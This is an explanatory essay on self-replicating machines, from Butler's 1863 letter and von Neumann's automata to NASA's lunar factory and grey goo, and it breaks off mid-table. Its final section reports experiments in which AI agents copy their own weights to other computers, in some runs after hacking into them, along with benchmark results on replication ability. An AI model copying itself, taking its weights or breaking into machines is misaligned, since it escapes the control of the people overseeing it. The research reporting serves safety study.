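# Self-replicating machines, runaway automation and human subservience: the arguments, the proposed safeguards and the Cold War nuclear analogy

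## What it would mean for humans to serve machines

People have worried since the age of steam that they might become servants of their machines. Writers have since extended the fear to factories that could build more factories, microscopic machines that copy themselves, and artificial intelligence (AI) programs. The fear covers several possibilities, and it is far from obvious that each would amount to servitude. Machines might multiply beyond anyone's control, acquire aims that conflict with human ones, or become so useful that nobody can do without them.

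### Butler's letter and the Erewhonian remedy

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a daily newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler applied the way of thinking in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery, which he described as a new kingdom of life with the lever as its common ancestor.

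Butler began by arguing that machines had advanced much faster than animals and plants, progressing from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. People drove the change by choosing which machines to keep and improve, so machines were selected for their usefulness to humans, much as organisms are shaped by natural selection. Engineers were also adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect had been for people.

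Butler observed that people feed, mend and scrap machines, and build the next generation because steam engines cannot reproduce. Since people and machines need each other, he predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would probably live better than in their "present wild state", because the machines would have reason to look after the people who tended them.

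Butler described both machines and humans as subservient. Early in the letter, "subservience to the use of man" is the trait for which machines are selected. Near the end, he wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", as more and more men spent their lives tending and developing machinery. The two are connected because the better a machine serves people, the more such machines they want, and the more labour they put into making and tending them.

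Butler ended by arguing that nobody can go back. He called for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to the primeval condition of the race. If readers thought this was impossible, he argued, that proved the servitude had already begun.

The letter grew into the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler enlarged it in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*, and he recalled in a later preface to the novel that he had written it before any other part of the book. The novel's narrator reaches a hidden country whose people once had advanced machinery but destroyed it under the influence of a learned treatise. The chapter *The Book of the Machines* presents this treatise, whose fictional author argues more carefully than Cellarius did. He fears how fast machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check this change while they still can. He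 also argues that the fact that present machines have little consciousness, as molluscs do, offers no security about future ones, because consciousness arose on an Earth that was once a hot ball with nothing conscious on it.

The Erewhonians' policy was milder than the letter's. They kept machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years, destroyed the rest and banned further invention. They reached the 271-year cut-off through a series of compromises. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats an inventor like someone with typhus. The policy followed a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that cut the population by about half. The anti-machinists used every improvement in weaponry they could find, including several new ones.

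Butler may not have meant any of this seriously. In May 1872 he wrote to Darwin that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said he had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity makes nonsense plausible. But he had a motive for saying so, because some critics thought he was laughing at the *Origin* and he wanted to reassure Darwin. Readers have still taken Butler's 1863 letter about machines seriously. TechSpot reported that it was circulating again on social media, where Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cited it to show that the question of pausing AI is more than 161 years old.

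Whether or not Butler was joking, the last step of his argument is weak. He inferred that people were servants of machines because they could no longer live without them. But his own letter observes that if every animal in Great Britain died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. People therefore need sheep and cattle too, yet nobody concludes that these animals rule them, so needing something is not enough to make people its servants.

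The prediction that machines would treat people kindly is also doubtful, because it assumes that machines would need people. Butler conceded that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". If machines could build their own successors, the main reason he gave for them to keep humans comfortable would no longer apply.

### Domination, dependence and displacement

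Subservience can be defined as a condition in which the needs or outputs of machines direct human activity and humans cannot in practice change this. The words "in practice" matter because a remedy can exist and still be too harmful to use. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, raised the question of whether society could "unplug" all its computers, or the agency that runs American social security. It concluded that retreat from a widely adopted technology is difficult or impossible, and often unwise. Undoing the industrial revolution, for example, would kill hundreds of millions of people.

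People tend to use "serving machines" for three different conditions. The first is domination, in which machines with aims of their own get people to act for those aims and resist attempts to stop them. Such aims need not involve consciousness. The treatise in *Erewhon* describes a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window and uses any soil it meets on the way. Butler's fictional author takes this for a low sort of cunning. Even if the potato has no cunning, a system that steers towards an outcome and works round obstacles is hard to control, whether or not it has a mind.

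Dependence means that people keep the machines running because stopping them would hurt too much, whether or not the machines have aims. Displacement means that machines do the work so well that nobody needs people for it. Displacement is not by itself subservience, because a displaced worker does not serve the machine, and with a good enough income it might feel like freedom. But people whom nobody needs have little to bargain with. Researchers now discuss a broad version of this problem as gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture.

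Nearly all of Butler's evidence showed human dependence on machines, but he concluded that machines would come to dominate humans and hold "the real supremacy" over the world. Only his remark about self-acting power, which was a guess in 1863, connects dependence to domination.

Early science fiction explored several forms of human subservience to machines. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a survey of the period's stories and futurology, begins with E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground while a global Machine meets their every bodily need. Disaster comes when the Machine's mending apparatus falls into disrepair. Butler's letter had described dependence on machines but not the danger that they might fail. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the factory work of making robots, and then rise against their human masters. They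 cannot produce more of their kind without a secret formula, however, so the last humans still have something to trade. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), humans have no such leverage, because the machines reproduce, design their own offspring and need no human servicing, and humanity dies out.

Under this definition, people can depend on a machine for their survival without serving it. A pacemaker, for example, is an implanted device that sends electrical pulses to keep a heart beating properly, and some patients would die without one. But they do not serve the device, because it directs almost none of what they do, apart from check-ups and a replacement when the battery runs down.

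A society that cannot turn off its power grid is a harder case. People string the lines, supply the fuel and staff the control rooms, so the grid's needs determine some of what people do, and a long shutdown would stop water pumps and hospitals. By Butler's reasoning this is already bondage. But people who cannot abolish the grid can still change its fuel, split it into sections, ration its output and decide how many workers it gets. They still need some grid, just as people needed cattle. People would be serving the grid if it required more and more human labour and nobody could limit the amount, or if no one still had the skill to redesign it.

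A courier's phone may set every pick-up, route and deadline, so that software directs nearly the whole working day, but the delivery firm could rewrite that software tomorrow. If the courier has no other way to earn a living, quitting is not a practical choice and the servitude may be real, but it is servitude to the firm rather than to the software.

Obeying a machine's owner differs from obeying the machine itself because a person can change the order. Without the software, the firm could hire a human dispatcher to give the same instructions. The remedies are those that work on people, such as courts, unions, rival employers and elections, and they would not work on a machine that pursued its own aims. The distinction can become unclear if the owner no longer understands the software, or would go bankrupt by switching it off while competitors left theirs on. That owner still owns the software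 but has lost the practical power to change anything, and is not much better placed than the courier.

### Copying, runaway growth and loss of control

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself, including the ability to copy, from materials or parts in its surroundings. Most industrial machinery doesn't qualify, because what it makes cannot make more of the machinery. Freitas and Gilbreath record an old objection based on this fact, that an automated assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever build an assembly line. The machine may use materials around it, as living things do when they make new living things out of inert matter. John Kemeny, a mathematician quoted in the NASA study, made this comparison in 1955 in reply to the objection that machines cannot create their like out of nothing. How raw the materials must be is a question of degree. A robot that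 had only to insert a fuse into a finished twin would reproduce in a sense too trivial to be interesting. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that a far more demanding version is logically possible.

Runaway automation is automation that speeds up further automation, so that its growth no longer depends on human labour or decisions. Freitas and Gilbreath describe how such a loop begins. Robots that make robots bring down the price of robots, people find more uses for cheaper robots, and the extra demand pays for more automation. They call the end result "superautomation". The loop they describe still depends on human customers, who could stop buying, so it is not yet runaway in the strict sense.

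Loss of control is a situation in which machines operate outside anyone's control and nobody can regain control, or only at extreme cost.

Self-replication, runaway automation and human subservience can each happen without the others. The NASA team proposed a laboratory demonstration in which a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and another set of arms from prepared parts. Such a machine would copy itself, but it would stop as soon as the technicians stopped supplying parts. Runaway automation does not require machines that copy themselves. Software might design better chips, automated plants might make them, and the better chips might run the software that designs the next ones. The owners could keep a working off-switch throughout, because people may still be able to stop growth that does not need their decisions.

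Humans can lose control of a machine without becoming subservient to it. A space probe with a dead receiver keeps taking readings, and no one can command it. But it is a single machine that makes no copies and harms nobody, and nobody serves it. Subservience is also possible without loss of control, since operators might be able to switch off every part of a system even though their society could not survive the shutdown.

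Freitas and Gilbreath warn that once a large population of small replicating machines has built up, humans may be almost physically unable to keep control of it unless they have severely limited its growth.

### Four outcomes

The same study, whose best-known proposal was a self-copying factory on the Moon, also considered how people and replicating machines might end up living together. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume lists four possible outcomes: people could dominate the machines, the machines could dominate people, the two could coexist as separate species, or they could form a symbiotic relationship. The team offered this list in reply to a writer named Wesley, who predicted in 1974 that machines would drive carbon-based life extinct. The team thought his prediction unduly pessimistic but called the ultimate outcome unknown and gave no odds.

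Each of the four is more complicated than its label suggests. The team asked whether it would not be slavery for people to dominate machines that had become intelligent and sensitive. Coexistence could still involve complete displacement, since a separate species of machines might have no use for humans. The team found symbiosis the most exciting prospect and thought humanity might achieve a kind of immortality through it, "at the price of being a part of a larger system". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts a similar hope from 1929, when the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to replace more and more of their body parts with synthetic ones and regarded "mechanical man" as the true continuation of evolution.

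All four outcomes treat the machines as a separate party, "an alien race of beings" in the study's phrase. The list omits the machines' owners and the possibility that people come to depend on machines that have no aims. But elsewhere the study describes industrial societies as very large symbiotic systems of people and machines that already replicate on Earth. If so, the fourth outcome happened long ago. In 1863 Butler described an early form of it, in which people and machines needed each other, and called it bondage. The disagreement is over whether people in such a system can still change its terms.

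## How a machine can copy itself, and how fast copies could multiply

According to an old argument, a machine could never build a copy of itself. A machine needs a description of whatever it builds, so it would need a description of itself. But that description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, which would have to include another, without end. Freitas and Gilbreath describe two related arguments. The first is that a machine with no description might inspect itself instead, but could never inspect the part that does the inspecting. The second is that copying might require a machine to comprehend itself, and a part supposedly cannot comprehend the whole.

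The mathematician John von Neumann found the flaw in the main one of these arguments. If the arguments were sound, nobody would need to worry about self-replicating machines.

### A tape with two uses

In a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine in a reservoir full of simple floating parts, and he thought that about a dozen kinds would be enough. The machine has three units. The constructor collects parts and builds any machine it is given instructions for. The copier duplicates any set of instructions without acting on them. The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order. The instructions are also made of parts and work like a punched tape.

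Von Neumann called the three units together D. Suppose someone writes a tape that describes D and inserts it into D. The machine then goes through these steps:

1. The constructor follows the tape and builds what it describes, a second D with an empty slot for a tape.
2. The copier makes a duplicate of the tape.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine.

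There are now two machines, each consisting of D and a tape that describes D. This avoids the regress because the tape describes only D. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, since the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann also pointed out that the construction isn't circular, because D is complete before anyone writes the tape.

Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways. They follow it to make proteins, and they copy it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann compared his tape to a gene five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

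The design can also do useful work. If the tape describes both D and another machine, the result copies itself and makes the other machine too. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, calls this a "maker-replicator" and credits von Neumann with the idea. This is why people who wanted factories but had no particular interest in artificial life took up his work.

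Von Neumann partly accepted the objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. He believed this was true of simple machines, but that above some minimum level of complexity a machine can make others as complex as itself, or more so.

Later researchers dealt with the objections about self-inspection. In 1976 Richard Laing, who afterwards joined the NASA team, described a machine that starts with no description of itself. It first builds a small analyser, which moves over the machine and records the type and position of each component. The machine then builds a copy from this record. Because the analyser examines the machine piece by piece, no part has to process the whole at once. Freitas and Gilbreath nonetheless recommended the stored tape for any real replicator, because the alternatives are more complicated.

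### Two models of self-copying

Von Neumann worked on two versions of his machine before he died in 1957. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, describes both in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969).

In the kinematic model, the machine floats on an endless lake among drifting parts. Some are switches and delays, which it can use to build a computer. The others are hands that move things, cutters, welders, rigid girders and sensors that recognise each kind of part. The tape that holds the machine's instructions is also made of girders, joined in a zigzag. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one, and its absence stands for a zero. The machine catches a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, and either welds it into place or throws it back.

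The picture is easy to grasp but hard to make exact. A proof would need precise rules for every movement, such as how the hand finds the right spot for the welder. Burks doubted that this was worth the effort, because the moving parts were too unlike real chemistry and mechanics to be interesting in themselves and too remote from questions of organisation and logic to help with those. Von Neumann therefore removed motion altogether, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

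The cellular model uses an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, a square's next state depends only on its current state and those of the four squares that share an edge with it. One state is blank. Twenty act as wiring, which carries, delays, splits or combines pulses. The other eight are brief intermediate states that a blank square passes through as it becomes wiring.

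A machine in this world is a pattern of squares. To build another, it extends an arm of active squares into a blank region and sends pulses along the arm to set the squares at its tip to the states specified on its tape. When the new body is complete, the machine copies the tape into it, starts it with a pulse, and withdraws the arm.

Von Neumann could analyse this version with full mathematical rigour, but nobody could run it at the time. One machine with its tape occupies about 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*, and the first implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995.

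The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it is of little use to an engineer. Neither model has to find fuel or energy, and neither repairs itself. The cellular machine cannot check that its building site is clear, and a stray signal can wreck it. Both models also have their raw materials supplied, whereas a real machine has to obtain its own. Finished switches drift past the kinematic machine, and blank squares surround the cellular one in every direction.

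### The lunar factory and the problem of closure

Closure is the share of a replicating system's materials, parts, energy and instructions that the system can supply itself. It was the central engineering problem of the NASA study.

The study came about because replication would greatly expand what NASA could do in space. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports a comparison that a NASA working group made in 1979. Starting with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a factory that first built more factories would take less than 20.

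The leaders of the 1980 study had quietly decided to avoid self-replication because they thought it too controversial. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, arrived in the third week and insisted that they include it, and four participants formed a separate team. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA never funded the team's plan.

The better known of the team's two designs starts with a 100-ton seed, about the payload of four Apollo landings. Robots unload the seed, melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and assemble the factory on it, a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc. One section of the factory separates the soil into chemical elements, another turns these into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. The factory takes one working year to set up and then makes 100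 tons of its own components a year, enough to double itself.

The team assumed a copying time of one year, which they called a "strawman". They estimated that a seed this fast would need a mass of 63 to 146 tons and a power supply of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They described their numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

To make everything in itself, such a factory needs a new machine for any part it cannot yet make, and that machine has parts of its own. Whether the list of parts ever stops growing depends on how many new kinds of part each kind adds on average. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever and closure, the ability to make every part, is impossible. If the average is below one, the list eventually stops growing. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if the average is 0.5, and with 10,000 if it is 0.9.

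Freitas and Gilbreath were confident that the process can converge, because human industry as a whole already makes all the machines it uses. But human industry is enormous and includes people as well as machines. Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

The team could calculate closure for raw materials by working out how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Their own design, restricted to 18 chemical elements, needed 45 kilograms. A factory using 84 elements in the proportions of American industry needed 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are extremely rare on the Moon. But in every case they examined, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, and nearly all the digging was for the last few per cent.

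It would therefore be cheaper to send the items that are hard to make from Earth. The study called these "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that such parts would make up 4 to 10 per cent of the total. But those studies looked at factories that were not meant to copy themselves. A replicator also has to reproduce all its own tools, so it might need a larger share of its parts from Earth.

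Storing the instructions has become the easy part. The team estimated that the complete program for copying the factory would need at most a trillion bits, an amount of memory they called state of the art. That is 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card.

### How close physical machines have come

The NASA team proposed developing a replicating factory in four phases, which can also be used to judge how far present machines have come. In Phase A, a robot builds a copy of itself in the laboratory from prepared parts, and the copy must pass a "fertility test" by building another. In Phase B, the robot also makes useful products. In Phase C, it gets only bars, sheets and ingots, so it must make its own parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D, it starts from soil and ore.

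Modular robots have come close to Phase A. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that a robot of four motorised cubes had assembled a second four-cube robot in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied the cubes at fixed points, and each cube already had its own motor and electronics. In July 2025 Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, described in *Science Advances* bar-shaped modules with magnets at their ends, which crawl and join into larger robots. One robot, a tetrahedron, added a bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could grow and replace damaged modules, which the group called "robot metabolism", but they could not make new modules.

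The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Unlike the modular robots, it can make parts from raw plastic, but it can't assemble them. A person has to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods and put the printer together by hand. In the NASA scheme, the RepRap has therefore partly reached Phase C without having passed Phase A.

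Robots have also helped to build robots in ordinary factories for decades. The Japanese firm Fanuc uses its own industrial robots to make more of them. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a plant that could make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year and said its humanoids would do some of the assembly. Using robots this way saves labour but hardly changes closure, because most of the parts still come from other firms.

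Research on lunar replicators concentrates on the parts that are hardest to make. Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada proposes printing electric motors from lunar materials and using vacuum tubes instead of chips. Vacuum tubes are bulky and slow, but a factory can make them with far simpler equipment. In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues modelled a lunar industry that begins with crude machines and imports the difficult parts, then makes more of its own equipment in each generation. Their model reached full closure after about 20 years, with as little as 12 tonnes landed from Earth. Both proposals are still designs and models, and no one has demonstrated Phase D.

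In every design except Ellery's, the missing part is the chip. The most advanced chips come from plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and use lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. One of those machines has more than 100,000 parts and weighs more than the lunar seed. A replicator might manage with cruder chips, which are easier to make, but even an old chip plant needs very pure silicon, clean rooms and many chemicals. An AI program avoids this problem by copying itself onto computers that people have already built.

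Chips weigh very little, so a replicator might reach 99 per cent closure by mass and still be unable to make a working copy without its suppliers.

### How fast copies multiply

If every machine copies itself in a time T and none ever stops, the population doubles every T. Starting from N0 machines, the number after a time t is

N = N0 × 2^(t/T).

The same formula works for the mass of factories. If a 100-ton seed factory doubled every year, it would take just over 24 years to match the output of the world's steel industry, which the World Steel Association put at close to 1.9 billion tonnes in 2024. After 24 doublings, the factories would weigh 100 × 2^24 tons, or about 1.68 billion tons, and because each makes its own mass in a year, that would also be their annual output.

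Under the NASA team's assumptions, this would take about 50 calendar years. Setup takes the first working year, and the team's table lists two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon would be idle during the two-week nights.

Freitas and Gilbreath also gave a much faster growth estimate, in which output reaches about 4 billion tons a year after 18 working years, compared with 13 million under simple doubling. This assumes that all the existing factories cooperate on each new one. The first new factory takes a year to build, the next half a year, the one after that a third of a year, and so on. Because new capacity gets to work sooner, the total grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. This is the best possible case, since every factory on the Moon must contribute to the same project without getting in the others' way.

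The size of the seed matters much less than the copying time. A seed of 10 tons would need only three or four more doublings to reach the same output. But if copying took five years instead of one, the 24 doublings would take 120 working years. Such growth is also easy to overlook at first, because ten doublings before the lunar industry matches world steel output, it produces only about a thousandth as much.

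The doubling could not continue indefinitely. At the NASA team's nominal 1.7 megawatts per seed, 24 doublings would require some 28 terawatts, about one and a half times humanity's current energy use. Three billion seeds would cover the Moon, and the population would reach that number during its 32nd doubling. Crowding could slow growth much earlier. Two participants in the summer study showed that if factories stand side by side, those in the middle soon have no free edge on which to build, so only the outer rim keeps growing. Freitas and Gilbreath replied that transport routes through the built-up area could keep the inner factories working.

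Imported parts impose a different limit. If 4 per cent of each factory has to come from Earth, then 1.68 billion tons of factories contain 67 million tons of imports, and shipments have to double every year as the factories do. Whoever supplies these vitamin parts can stop the growth by not sending them. This would be easy for factories on the Moon. On Earth, a replicator might buy or steal them, although the supplier could still notice the orders.

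The doubling formula assumes that machines never break and nobody destroys them. Dividing the copying rate by the removal rate accounts for both and gives the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it breaks or is destroyed. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. A population grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, whatever its starting size.

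Machines that would double in number every year if none were lost each make about 0.69 copies per year (the natural logarithm of 2). If each machine lasts ten years on average, the reproduction number is 6.9 and the population grows almost as fast as it would without losses. If people find and dismantle machines after an average of one year, the reproduction number falls to 0.69, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to fewer than 50 within ten years. The break-even point is an average life of about 17 months. People can therefore shrink the population without catching every machine at once or preventing all copying, provided they keep removing machines faster than new ones appear.

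### Grey goo

Seventeen months is a comfortable margin because a lunar factory is large and slow. The most famous scenario of runaway copying involves small, fast machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build things by positioning molecules. His example was a replicator of about a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings, which would take ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion of them. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before.

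That replicator operated in a bottle and depended on people to fill it. Later in the book, Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He reported that people in the field called this the grey goo problem.

If replicators doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, their population would keep growing unless they survived for an average of 24 minutes or less. No police force or army could find and destroy microscopic machines that quickly over a large area, so nobody could stop them once they had spread. The argument therefore depends on whether such replicators could exist and keep up that speed.

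In 2000 Robert Freitas, who had edited the NASA volume, published a calculation of the limits on what he called "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. He accepted that such replicators might be possible and asked how fast they could spread, which is limited by how fast they can move. They also need particular chemical elements, and copying stops if they run out of one that is scarce in living matter. This second limit depends on the design, because a replicator that needs mostly carbon could find it in any plant or animal.

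Energy is a harder limit to overcome. Freitas estimated that turning biomass into replicators would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, several times what dry plant matter releases when it burns. The replicators would have to use most of the biomass for fuel or collect sunlight, which supplies energy slowly.

The energy also ends up as heat. Life on Earth has a dry weight of about a trillion tonnes. If replicators converted all of it in three days at Freitas's energy cost, they would release heat at about three times the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight, and they would have to keep working in that heat. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months to convert it all while warming the planet by only about 4°C. Faster replicators would release heat more quickly, and people would notice them sooner.

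If the energy estimate is about right, this calculation rules out the loss of the biosphere in a "matter of days". Twenty months is still a short time in which to lose it, and the calculation does not show that grey goo is impossible or harmless. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough for people to deploy defences. This would require people to keep watch and have the defences ready.

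Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he imagined an assembler that picks up atoms and places them one at a time. He argued that every atom near the site of a chemical reaction affects the others, so the assembler would have to control all of them. It would need many fingers to do this, and because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would not all fit (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

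Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, he pointed to the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that builds proteins by joining small molecules in a programmed order. His assemblers would likewise bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let ordinary chemistry bond them. Smalley accepted that fingers would not work, but wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry an assembler would use if it did not use water. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning could work without a solvent. Smalley was unconvinced, and accused Drexler and the people around him of having scared children.

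Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. Bacteria copy themselves using molecular machinery, so self-replication at that scale cannot be impossible in general. But grey goo would require a dry, hard, fast and omnivorous machine, and bacteria are not evidence that one is possible. Smalley's question about the chemistry was fair, and a working example would have been the best answer. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might be, or which reactions they could carry out.

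By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, since a fixed factory could do the work. A machine that can move about, live off natural materials and copy itself is much harder to design than one that makes products from supplied chemicals, and a manufacturer would gain nothing from the extra abilities. Someone would therefore have to build grey goo on purpose, "with great difficulty and little incentive"; a factory accident would not produce it. Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons made with the same technology were a more pressing danger. Drexler told *Nature* he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

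The point about accidents is persuasive, because full closure has proved so hard to achieve on purpose that it is difficult to see how anyone could achieve it by mistake. The point about incentives is weaker, because it holds for manufacturers, but a government or group that wanted a weapon might have other incentives and would need to succeed only once. After that, the number of machines would depend on the reproduction number, whatever the builders had intended.

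## AI programs that copy themselves

An AI program can run on computers that people have already built, so it avoids most of the closure problem that has delayed self-copying factories. People make the chips, pay for the electricity and replace broken fans. The program has to supply only its own instructions, much as von Neumann's floating machine could copy itself using ready-made parts.

### What a copy needs

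An AI program that copies itself is built around a large language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, including commands for a computer. The model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. A working copy of the program also needs software that runs the weights and returns answers, and a harness, which makes the model an agent by passing its commands to the computer and the results back to it.

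An agent can copy a model's files without understanding them, just as von Neumann's copier duplicated the tape without interpreting it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy a model of about 119 gigabytes from one computer to another.

The computer is harder to get. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the weights must fit into the chips' memory. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers how to detect a loss of control over AI, puts the minimum for one of the most capable systems at eight to sixteen GPUs, and at 72 or more for some designs. Smaller models need fewer GPUs. The 119-gigabyte model ran on two, and a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) ran on one.

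The agent must also have access to its own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on company servers, so a program that calls one of these models over the internet can copy its harness but not the model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that if OpenAI shut down the server, the original and the copy would both stop. Most replication experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

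### Ability, tendency and persistence

Air and colleagues distinguish between capability, which is whether a system can copy itself if it tries, and propensity, which is whether it tries. People have been writing worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, since the 1980s. Worms can copy themselves, but nobody thinks they have any inclination to do so. They spread because their authors wrote them to.

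Software that copies itself already exists. An AI agent might be more adaptable, because it could work out how to get onto a machine its author had never considered and how to run there.

A single copy is also far from a self-sustaining population. To keep spreading, the copies would have to find new computers, pay for or steal them, and recover when people removed some of the copies. Researchers call this combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, a catastrophically dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. But some systems with these abilities might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm.

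### Copying onto a machine within reach

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Llama model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and the Qwen model in nine. The main caveat, which BGR also pointed out, is that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves.

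The group's larger 2025 study tested 32 models, with ten trials for each. Without a set procedure or human help, an agent had to move its weights and programs to a second device, install whatever was missing and start a copy that answered queries and did not depend on the original. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at that size to 70 per cent for a model with 123 billion parameters.

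Ten trials is a small number, so the count of eleven may be too low. A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten trials about 35 per cent of the time. But the task was fairly easy. The second "device" was a virtual machine on the researchers' own server, and they had given the agent access to it. The start-up programs already existed, so the agent only had to find and run them.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on parts of the replication task and reported that the models could do only a few of them. The models Pan and colleagues tested ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues suspected that the harnesses explained the difference, but the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for anyone to check. The tasks probably mattered too, because copying files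 to a machine within reach is much easier than having to acquire a machine first.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which covers more of the process. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's servers, setting up copies on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The number of leading models tested is five in the paper's abstract but seven in AISI's post about the work.

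The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, according to Air and colleagues, when it had ten attempts at each task and a single success counted as a pass. The models were good at tasks such as navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers, but bad at setting up copies and keeping access to a machine. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving rapidly.

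RepliBench scores the steps separately, and AISI does not claim that a model that passed every task could carry out the whole sequence, in which one early mistake can make every later step fail. Pan's group had tested a whole sequence, but it was short and began after the hardest step.

According to Air and colleagues' summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, scores for replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

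### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a first step that was missing from earlier tests. Their agents had to break into a second computer before they could copy anything to it. Across more than 1,000 runs, they varied the model, the wording of the task and the security weakness in the target computer. A run counted as a success if the copy answered queries.

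The models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not access their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Qwen models copied themselves. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which changes the rates substantially for some models. The last column below includes those runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
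|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
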